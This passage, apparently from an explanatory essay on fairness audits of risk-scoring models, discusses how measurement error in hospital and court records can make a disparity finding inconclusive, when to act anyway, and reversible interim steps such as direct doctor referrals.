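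| What survives | Black patients are sicker at the cut-off, unless White patients' files are less than 79% as complete as theirs | A true gap between 0 and 1.0, if group A's files are complete and group B's are 80% to 100% complete |
| Conclusion | Disparity | Inconclusive |

The auditor should choose the range of error before seeing the results and justify the choice, for example with a study of recording in similar hospitals. Without such evidence, the auditor can still report how much error would reverse the conclusion and let readers judge whether that much error is likely.

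### Acting on an inconclusive result

The drawback of calling an audit inconclusive is that the model usually stays in use. A hospital that waits two years for a disability survey will run two more rounds of enrolment with the same score. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid a false pass by treating equity as a diagnostic, but a hospital could take the lack of a verdict as permission to keep using the model.

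Acting on a bad measure can also do harm. In an experiment with census data, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the women's outcomes and then forced a model to have equal true positive rates on the corrupted data. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose outcomes were correct. In the Pennsylvania example, the apparent overestimate for white offenders may not be real, and lowering their scores to correct it could widen racial disparities in sentencing.

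The decision depends on which mistake is worse. If leaving a real disparity in place does four times as much harm as correcting one that does not exist, acting makes sense when the chance that the disparity is real exceeds 20%. In care management, a mistaken correction would probably give some places to people who are slightly less ill than those they replace. Changing a tool used to decide who goes to prison or which children are removed from their homes requires stronger evidence if the change would put anyone at greater risk of those outcomes.

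Some steps are worth taking under either explanation. A health system could let doctors refer patients directly, or reserve some places for people with few recorded visits. It could reverse either change if later evidence does not support it. It should also set a date for collecting the independent measure and state which result would lead it to change or withdraw the model.
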